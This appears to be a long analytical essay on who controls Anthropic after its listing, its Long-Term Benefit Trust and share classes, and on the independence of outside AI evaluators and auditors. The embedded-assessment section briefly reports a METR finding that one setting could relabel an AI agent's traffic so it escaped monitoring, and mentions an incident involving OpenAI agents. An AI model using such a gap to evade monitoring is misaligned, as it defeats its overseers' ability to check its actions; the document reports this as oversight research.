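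| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; one seat empty |

The business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted that directors appointed by the trust became a majority of Anthropic's board on 14 April 2026, when the company announced Narasimhan's appointment. The majority ended a few weeks later, in May, when Jay Kreps, who held the trust's fourth seat, resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October.

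The vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months, the trust's directors could not win a vote against the other three, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, and there is no evidence that Anthropic stopped them.

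After the listing, the trust still elects a majority of the directors, but the founders now control the election of the rest. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the two groups can together elect every director. Outside investors can no longer fill any seat on their own.

### What the trust can do about a release

The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. According to the S-1, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions, but the trust could do this only through the directors it chooses.

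Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. The trustees would have to:

1. Find out about the release in time.
2. Persuade the trust's four directors to oppose it.
3. Replace any of those directors who refused.
4. Rely on the four to outvote the other three, and to dismiss the chief executive if he ignored the board.

These steps could take longer than the release itself. The charter that loops described gave the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or selling a majority of the company's shares, but neither example covers an ordinary product release. The notice period for selling or transferring shares with at least half of the votes was only five calendar days.

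The trust may also have less freedom to choose directors than its share suggests. It appears to have a voting agreement with other shareholders. The agreement was not public on 7 October, and according to loops, it might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

Other shareholders' agreements have also limited the board. An earlier charter required certain matters, listed in a private agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four directors could not have approved those matters alone. The September 2026 charter no longer contained this rule, though loops thought a separate agreement with investors probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

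### How trustees get and lose their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company has no formal vote on renewals. Schuett and colleagues favour the same method for advisory panels.

One-year terms also let the trustees change the trust's membership quickly. If a simple majority is enough to elect trustees, three of the five could replace the other two within a year. A trustee who disagrees with colleagues might therefore keep quiet to win another term, as directors do in Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model.

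Anthropic says the arrangements insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company. That presumably rules out owning its shares, but doesn't establish who pays the trustees or how much. The rules on pay and removal would normally be in the trust agreement, which was still private on 7 October. According to loops, Anthropic might publish it as part of the listing. If the agreement lets the company remove a trustee during a term, the trustees' right to elect their successors protects them much less.

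The trust has had several long vacancies and has changed most of its members:

- **2023:** The first trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny.
- **December 2023 and April 2024:** Matheny left to avoid conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. Christiano left for a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.
- **June 2025:** Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, filled one of the two empty seats.
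- **January 2026:** Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined. Shah praised his background in law, governance and international affairs in Anthropic's announcement.
- **June 2026:** Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined.
- **October 2026:** Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported.

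*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by 26 October the trustees were Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one seat empty. Shah, the chair, was the only original trustee left. Bahl, Robinson and Cuéllar had left, but the list of trustees doesn't show whether they resigned, reached the end of a term or sought another without getting it.

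Matheny and Christiano had ordinary reasons to leave, and neither departure suggests that Anthropic was removing critics. The delay in replacing them is harder to excuse, since two of the five seats stayed empty for more than a year after Christiano left. The smaller trust could still elect directors, but fewer people shared the work and each trustee's vote counted for more.

The trust also lost technical expertise when Christiano left. The four trustees in October 2026 came mainly from global health, national security, economics and physics. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can choose capable directors without running safety tests themselves, but they may find it harder to tell when a director has misunderstood a test.

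### The founders' and employees' shares

Anthropic now has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
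| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share gives them a majority of this vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. It doesn't let them choose the directors whom the trust chooses.

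Each founder who remains in the founders' company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven founders can therefore decide the general vote, or two if only three remain. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

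The founders' voting power is much larger than their ownership. Together they held about 1.7 billion Class A shares at the end of September, including some stock options. Bercea puts the total after the listing at 13.22 billion Class A and Class N shares, so the founders owned roughly an eighth of the company.

Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve an arrangement giving its seven co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. People familiar with the plan said it would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control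 AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

The founders have a respectable reason to hold a separate voting share. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares and would ordinarily lose votes by doing so. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F share. But the arrangement also protects the founders if shareholders object to how they run the company, including on safety.

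An employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. Class E shares expire when the founders' share does.

### What a larger board would mean for the trust

Shareholders of a Delaware company can usually change the bylaws that set the size of its board, so Anthropic's founders might be able to use their majority to enlarge the company's board. They could not do this alone if the charter or bylaws require consent from the board or the trust.

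The trust has some protection in either case. NDTV Profit describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's authorised seats, which include empty ones. If this rule applies to a board of any size, a board of nine would need at least five directors chosen by the trust, so the founders could not weaken the trust just by adding seats and filling them.

The table shows why the wording matters, assuming that the trust's four directors want to stop a release, the other three want to allow it, and new directors vote with whoever chose them.

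| Change to the board | Votes to stop the release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 7 | Stopped |
| One of the trust's directors leaves | 3 of 6 | Tie |
| One of the trust's directors changes sides | 3 of 7 | Allowed |
| Two seats added, with one for the trust | 5 of 9 | Stopped |
| Two seats added, with both for the founders | 4 of 9 | Allowed |

The final change would violate the trust's right to elect a majority. As a shareholder, the trust could ask a court to block it, and the Delaware rulings on board size might help. Those rulings would be less useful if a director resigned or came to agree with the founders. The trust has a majority of only one, so it needs all four of its seats filled to keep that majority.

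### The 2023 override and its critics

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" rules that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said it included these rules because the trust was experimental. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

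An override has a legitimate purpose, because trustees who choose their own successors could become negligent or pursue aims that have little to do with safety. If nobody outside the trust could correct this, the trust might become captured. But an override that is too easy to use would let shareholders remove the trust as soon as the trustees opposed them.

Critics focused on this second danger. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If a few large investors together held enough votes to meet the threshold, they could have taken away the trust's power.

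The charter turned out to be more protective than this criticism suggested. It allowed Anthropic to convert the trust's special shares into ordinary ones, which would end the trust's right to elect directors. ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes two possible levels of shareholder support for this:

- Several classes of shareholders could agree separately. They included holders of at least half of the Series A preferred shares and holders of at least 75% of the votes attached to other preferred shares.
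- Shareholders with at least 85% of the company's general voting power could agree, leaving out the trust's own shares.

But the conversion also needed the trust's consent. The updated analysis in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* concluded that the special shares would last indefinitely unless the trust agreed to convert them. While the shares existed, Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers. The analysis also withdrew an earlier suspicion that Anthropic could use another part of the charter to take away those powers.

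This correction covered the charter but not the private trust agreement. In October 2026, loops also found no clause in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the override must be in the agreement. The 85% figure is therefore not evidence of what the 2023 override required, since the override could work without the trustees' consent. The critics were wrong about the charter but right that outsiders could not check how secure the trust was.

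### Who can override the trust after the listing

According to thezvi's reading of the S-1, the founders and employees have together been able to overrule the trust since the listing. The founders would vote through their Class F share and other employees through their Class E shares. The founders would need the support of the employees, but not of the trustees or public shareholders. thezvi doesn't say what proportion of employee votes is required, or whether overruling the trust includes abolishing it.

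The 2023 rule let a supermajority of shareholders, including outside investors, override the trust, whereas the new rule gives that power to people who founded the company or work there. They may care more about Anthropic's mission than outside investors do, especially as employees gain votes by pledging shares to charity. But the trust's directors are supposed to oversee these same people's decisions.

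If the trust's four directors dismissed Dario Amodei because he insisted on releasing a dangerous model, founders and employees loyal to him might try to overrule the trust. At OpenAI in 2023, staff had to threaten to leave before the directors gave way. Anthropic's staff may be able to get a similar result by voting, with much less damage to the company.

That possibility complicates what Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told investors and clients after OpenAI's crisis. He said the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A formal override might make a long standoff less likely, but it could do so by helping the chief executive's supporters win, even if the directors had good reason to dismiss him.

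Employees could also protect the trust by refusing to support the founders. Their independence would depend partly on which employees hold most of the Class E votes. Senior managers who have pledged many shares might have more votes than a large group of junior safety researchers, and may be closer to the founders.

Business partners such as Amazon and Google have no formal part in this override because their shares are non-voting. Anthropic still depends on them for computing power. Bercea reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google. A partner can put pressure on a board without having a vote, as Microsoft did during OpenAI's crisis.

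The founders' and employees' shares expire together, so their joint override should end when too few founders remain. The trust's share has no expiry date, and thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

Anthropic has also planned for what happens if the trust's special share disappears or someone else acquires it. According to the S-1, the reason is to preserve "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but only shareholders could sue over how they balanced that purpose against profit.

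### The board's committees

Listed companies normally need independent directors to oversee the choice of new board members. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, makes an exception for a "controlled company", in which one person or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. The company has used the exception to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, as The Standard reported.

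The trust exists to give the board some independence from management, but its power also lets Anthropic put a manager on the committee that helps choose directors. This matters less for the trust's seats, since the trust elects those directors itself. The founders can decide who fills the other seats, whatever an independent committee recommends, but such a committee could at least propose candidates the founders had not considered or object to a poor choice.

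Shivdasani and Yermack's study covered only chief executives who help choose directors, but there is a similar risk of less independent appointments with Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Nominating committees often also recommend members for other board committees. If Anthropic's does, she could influence who oversees the company's safety work.

Anthropic also has a safety and risk committee. At the time of the October filing, its members were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust had elected both to their seats, though loops had to infer this for Liddell because Anthropic didn't say who chose him when it announced his appointment.

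Neither member is an AI researcher. Narasimhan has spent more than two decades in medicine and global health, so he has experience judging whether a product's benefits justify its risks. Liddell has worked in government. They may still need technical advice from people outside management.

A committee of two is also easy to change. If both members opposed a release, replacing one with a supporter would split the committee evenly. Under Delaware's default rules, the full board can replace a member without asking the trust. The trust's directors could prevent this if all four of their seats were filled and they voted together. With one of those seats empty, the vote could tie three to three, and the tie-breaking rule in the earlier charter would have let the chief executive decide.

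The trust could respond by removing one of its directors from the board, which would also remove that person from the committee. But it could not appoint a replacement to the committee directly. It would have to elect a new director and then rely on the board to appoint that person.

It is also unclear whether the committee could halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee can. Kevin Frazier's reading of the prospectus leaves open whether managers must take such decisions to the board. If they don't have to, the committee may learn of a release too late to object.

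## Evaluators and auditors chosen by the companies they check

A company that dislikes an outside evaluator can let the contract end and hire another firm, without having to remove anyone from a seat. It can also pay for a shorter review or grant less access next time. An evaluator that wants more work may therefore soften its report without being asked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that hiring arrangements change what auditors report comes from a study of pollution audits in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

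The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often less than a proper audit cost.
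3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on visits they did not announce.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these rechecks earned more.

The researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract the regulator's attention than readings far below it.

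Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. The improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new one.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system increased this difference in average pollution considerably. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

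Gujarat had rules on auditor independence before the experiment. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting while plants still chose and paid their auditors.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate one cause

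Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They measured the 80% reduction in the final audit season, when all four parts were in force, so nobody can say how much of the reduction came from random assignment alone.

Some parts would probably not have worked alone. Central payment would still have left auditors with a reason to be lenient if plants had chosen them, since leniency would win them the next job. A higher fee without rechecks might have made fabricating readings more profitable.

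There is limited evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new system. Auditors working under it reported pollution levels about 0.26 standard deviations higher once the accuracy payments began. That suggests the payments had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise when the payments started, so something else may have changed at the start of the second year. There is also tentative evidence that a recent recheck made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system.

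An AI company that let someone else choose its auditor, but allowed no rechecks, might not get the same results. Rechecks are also harder for AI. Two teams can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, but two AI evaluators may disagree about what to measure. A test that finds no dangerous behaviour may also have been too weak to detect it. A second evaluator could still repeat a random sample of tests on the same saved version of a model, which would at least expose careless or invented results.

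The Gujarat regulator also acted on unfavourable reports. In the year before the study, it had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Making reports on AI models more honest would have less effect if nobody could penalise the developer for ignoring them.

### How AI companies choose and limit evaluators

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether they need an outside evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which promise external evaluations "as appropriate", and of OpenAI, which promises them "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends them "where appropriate" in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's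 framework 25% for its commitment to having third parties replicate evaluations, because the framework promised outside work only when the developer thought it necessary.

This discretion can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. If a company had ten internal systems and invited outsiders to examine only the three it trusted most, the reports could be accurate and still mislead readers about the other seven.

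Legal requirements leave companies less choice about whether to be reviewed. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use qualified independent evaluators under specified conditions. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law. But a developer that retains an auditor still chooses and hires it, as the plants in Gujarat did.

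Companies also gain influence by controlling access to their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that the conditions of access can also favour fast, quantitative tests over slower studies of how people use a system. A company could therefore get a narrower review without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

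### The first embedded assessments

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely before release. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first one at Anthropic in March 2026. It examined the systems that monitor Anthropic's own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. For example, changing a single setting could relabel an agent's traffic so that it avoided monitoring entirely. METR said some flaws would have been hard to find without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

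METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had planned two days on site but agreed to more visits, six days in total, so that the evaluators could clarify questions. The table compares these two assessments with the one that Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November.

| Assessment | Team and time | Limits on access | Control over publication |
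|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | One person for three weeks | Covered only some of the monitoring systems | METR did not need approval to publish, but left out some context without marking each omission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | A small team for six days | Could not query the model involved or directly access relevant infrastructure data | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
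| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff it has not approved | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo has more people and time than the earlier teams, but according to thezvi, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no written trace might never become public.

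### The September 2026 commitments

The November agreements followed larger promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have continuing access, desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated general support.

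Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control by the company, and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

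Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

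Anthropic's distinction has a practical basis, since a newcomer is more likely to misread an unfamiliar system. But it also lets Anthropic decide when an evaluator has earned full control over its reports, and a new firm may not want to publish harsh criticism before then. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, while the two companies were still working out the terms of access and reporting.

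OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors fell short of Altman's promise, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, she said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. But Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the programme gave deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

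Employees must also feel free to speak to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside evaluators. The public evidence does not establish who is right, but even a mistaken belief that talking to evaluators is dangerous could make staff less open with them.

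### The 31 December deadline

By 31 December, the six signatories of the White House accord are due to hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce internal controls that stop models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later.

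The accord's wording is "independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company may be able to meet the deadline with an existing arrangement. thezvi reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and considers that plausible. The officials and companies agreed the deadline in early December, so companies that had not already chosen an auditor had less than a month to do so. That favours firms they already know.

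Hiring an auditor doesn't give the auditor any power over a release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that outsiders at most AI laboratories can ask questions, issue warnings or publish, but cannot stop anything. They suggest that companies could later sign contracts giving an outside supervisor authority to stop a system, and that laws could eventually make these arrangements permanent. They point out that banking supervision began as an agreement among banks and later became law.

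### Rules for independent auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several rules to protect auditors from the companies they check:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement should prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, should have to wait before starting certain work.
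- The industry should urgently explore ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

They also recommend an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees accounting firms. This body could punish a poor auditor by withdrawing its accreditation. The regulator in Gujarat had a similar power but rarely had reliable evidence of who was cheating until the rechecks began. An oversight body for AI auditors would also need to repeat some of the auditors' work.

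Some of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain work if companies bought more audits, so they have an interest in the main recommendation. But the independence rules would restrict them too, so the rules are harder to dismiss as self-serving.

The AI Evaluator Forum has set minimum conditions for evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and refuse any payment that depends on the result.

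The meaning of "significant" matters most for income and shares. An evaluator that earns most of its money from one developer might not survive losing that client, even if its fee never depends on a particular finding. An evaluator that owns shares in the developer gains when a successful release raises their value. Disclosing these interests doesn't remove them. US rules for financial auditors go further by defining which financial, employment and business relationships make an auditor insufficiently independent.

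A strict limit on the share of an evaluator's income that can come from any one client would be difficult to meet in such a small industry. If the limit were 15%, an evaluator funded only by the accord's six signatories, in equal amounts, would need other clients or grants, because each signatory would provide almost 17% of its income.

Companies' concern for secrecy makes this harder. Reuters says they discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A ban on individual staff would still let an organisation send different people to different companies, but a ban on the whole organisation would make it more dependent on a single client. On US drug committees, members with ties only to the company under review voted more favourably, while those who also had ties to its competitors did not.

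Evaluators on long assignments may also become friendly with the people they check. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, since internal systems change too quickly for occasional visits. They suggest rotating evaluators, as US nuclear regulators do with inspectors stationed at power plants, or having colleagues outside the company review the evaluators' findings. But with rotation, each new evaluator must learn the company's systems from the beginning.

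### Separating payment from choice

A common fund could reduce auditors' dependence on particular clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading developers pool money in an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first members and provide some of the initial money. Philanthropists have paid for much of the assessment work so far, but their support is unpredictable and too small for a larger system.

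The fund would resemble the central pool in Gujarat, but the Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own organisation. No single company could punish a critic by withholding payment, but the companies together could still favour lenient evaluators if the Forum also chose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money, distributing it and selecting qualified evaluators as separate tasks. Companies could collect the money while an independent body distributed it and selected the evaluators.

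In a voluntary scheme, a company could also leave the fund after a bad report. A legal duty to contribute would prevent that, but lawmakers would then have to decide who runs the fund, and companies might try to influence that choice.

### Industry influence on government reviewers

Governments can evaluate models themselves, so that the company doesn't choose the evaluator. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with developers to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But government reviewers can also lose their posts quickly. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was reportedly pushed out as the center's head after four days, according to the same article. His short tenure doesn't show whether the cause was his ties to Anthropic, his views or something else.

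AI companies can also influence officials who never work for them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. The table shows the channels of industry influence that the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
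| Advocacy | Companies take part directly in policymaking, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers give extra weight to prestigious people in the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage, which then affects policy | 7 |

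These numbers measure how often a channel came up, not how strongly it affected any decision. The researchers gave the experts a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. They found participants partly through referrals and excluded anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews do not include the companies' own account of what they do.

Wei and colleagues count influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence it had. Companies can also give officials technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

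The US Department of Homeland Security's AI board included the heads of AI companies, who could tell the government how their systems worked but also had an interest in how it treated their companies. Their seats gave the industry a direct way to influence the government and a chance to help set the agenda. That alone does not show capture, which would require evidence that the board's advice served the companies at the public's expense and that the government followed it.

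### Whether enough independent evaluators exist

Strict independence rules could exclude many qualified people. Charnock and colleagues argue that banning everyone with past connections to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable, because so few people have the expertise. Some assessments need skills comparable to those of a developer's senior alignment researchers, which people usually acquire by working at a leading developer. Long waiting periods could also discourage researchers from becoming evaluators by limiting their later careers.

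The shortage is a good reason to accept evaluators with industry experience, provided they disclose it and avoid work in which they have a direct interest. It is a weaker reason to let a company choose and pay its own evaluator. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when someone else assigned them, paid them and checked their work, so the state did not have to find new auditors without ties to industry.

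Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, and they measured much the same things. But OpenAI's four embedded assessors have different specialities, so a random draw could send experts on the inner workings of models to investigate a company's security procedures. An independent body could instead choose from evaluators with the right skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations could also work together when none has all the expertise an audit needs, which would let a specialist with close industry ties contribute without controlling the final report.

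## Safeguards for membership and how far companies have adopted them

When an independent body chooses the reviewers, a company can't pick the people it expects to give a friendlier verdict. It may still be able to add seats, leave seats empty, let a critic's term run out or rewrite the rules. The table lists nine safeguards against such changes and what a company could still do under each.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it leaves open |
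|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | Adding seats or abolishing a critic's seat | Replacement, and leaving seats empty |
| Outside appointing power | The company choosing friendly newcomers | Removals, vacancies and a poor choice of appointer |
| For-cause removal | Removing a member during a term because of a vote | Expansion, and refusing another term |
| Staggered terms | Replacing everyone at once | Gradual replacement, and expansion |
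| Deadlines for filling vacancies | Shrinking a body by leaving seats empty | Filling the seats with allies |
| Pay from an independent pool | Cutting members' pay after an unwelcome decision | Every change of members |
| A charter the company cannot amend alone | Abolishing the body or its other safeguards | Bypassing the body or giving it less to review |
| Published votes and dissents | Hiding the effect of a change | Every change, if the company accepts the publicity |
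| Notice to a regulator | Changing members quietly | Every change, unless the regulator can object |

### Size and vacancies

A rule fixing a body's size works best when it sets an exact number rather than a range. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues published a term sheet for a new independent body that would judge companies' public answers about who can stop their AI systems. The term sheet allows five to seven seats. If three of five members were ready to reject a company's answer, adding two members friendly to the company would leave the three in a minority of three to four.

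Fixing the exact number of members prevents the body from growing when it has more work or faces a new kind of risk. Schuett and colleagues note that larger boards can examine cases in more detail, although qualified people are hard to find and a big group takes longer to agree. A charter could allow growth but bar new members from voting on cases the company submitted before they joined.

A deadline for filling vacancies would have helped Anthropic's trust, which had two of its five seats empty for more than a year. But a deadline achieves little if the appointer can miss it without consequence, so the charter also needs a default for when that happens, such as letting the remaining members fill the seat.

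Deadlines can lead to hasty choices. A two-month limit would have ruled out the US vaccine committee's traditional two-year search for members. Departing members could also stay until their successors arrive. That avoids a gap, but an appointer who likes the departing member then has no reason to hurry. It also doesn't help when someone leaves because of a conflict of interest.

### Appointments

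The first appointments matter most, because a bad choice can threaten the board's survival, as it did at Google in 2019. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often make these appointments. The term sheet reserves seats for people from particular fields, including AI safety research, law and institutional investment, and excludes any laboratory or fund being judged. It doesn't specify who picks the first members.

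Once a body fills its own vacancies, the company can no longer steer it through appointments, but no one else can correct it either. Members may choose people who think as they do, so a weak body may stay weak for years. Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of a central organisation that would oversee several companies' ethics boards. Someone would then have to appoint and oversee that organisation. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the problem has no final solution, since every checker needs another checker.

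### Removal

Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. They say a member's substantive decisions should never count as a reason. The term sheet allows removal only by a majority of the other members and lists no grounds for it.

The term sheet's rule prevents the company from removing members, but members can still remove one another. On a body of five, removal takes three of the other four votes, so three members who favour the company could expel both of its critics, one after the other. The rule also protects three members who neglect their work, because the other two don't have enough votes to remove any of them. Raising the requirement to two thirds would change nothing, because two thirds of four votes rounds up to three.

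Requiring a stated cause for removal would protect critics better, as long as someone outside the dispute decides whether the cause is real. It would also make poor members harder to remove. A member who is slow, out of date or often absent may not have committed misconduct, so the body would have to wait for their term to end. Defining cause broadly enough to cover poor performance would solve that problem, but it would also give the company a pretext for removing a critic.

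### Staggered terms

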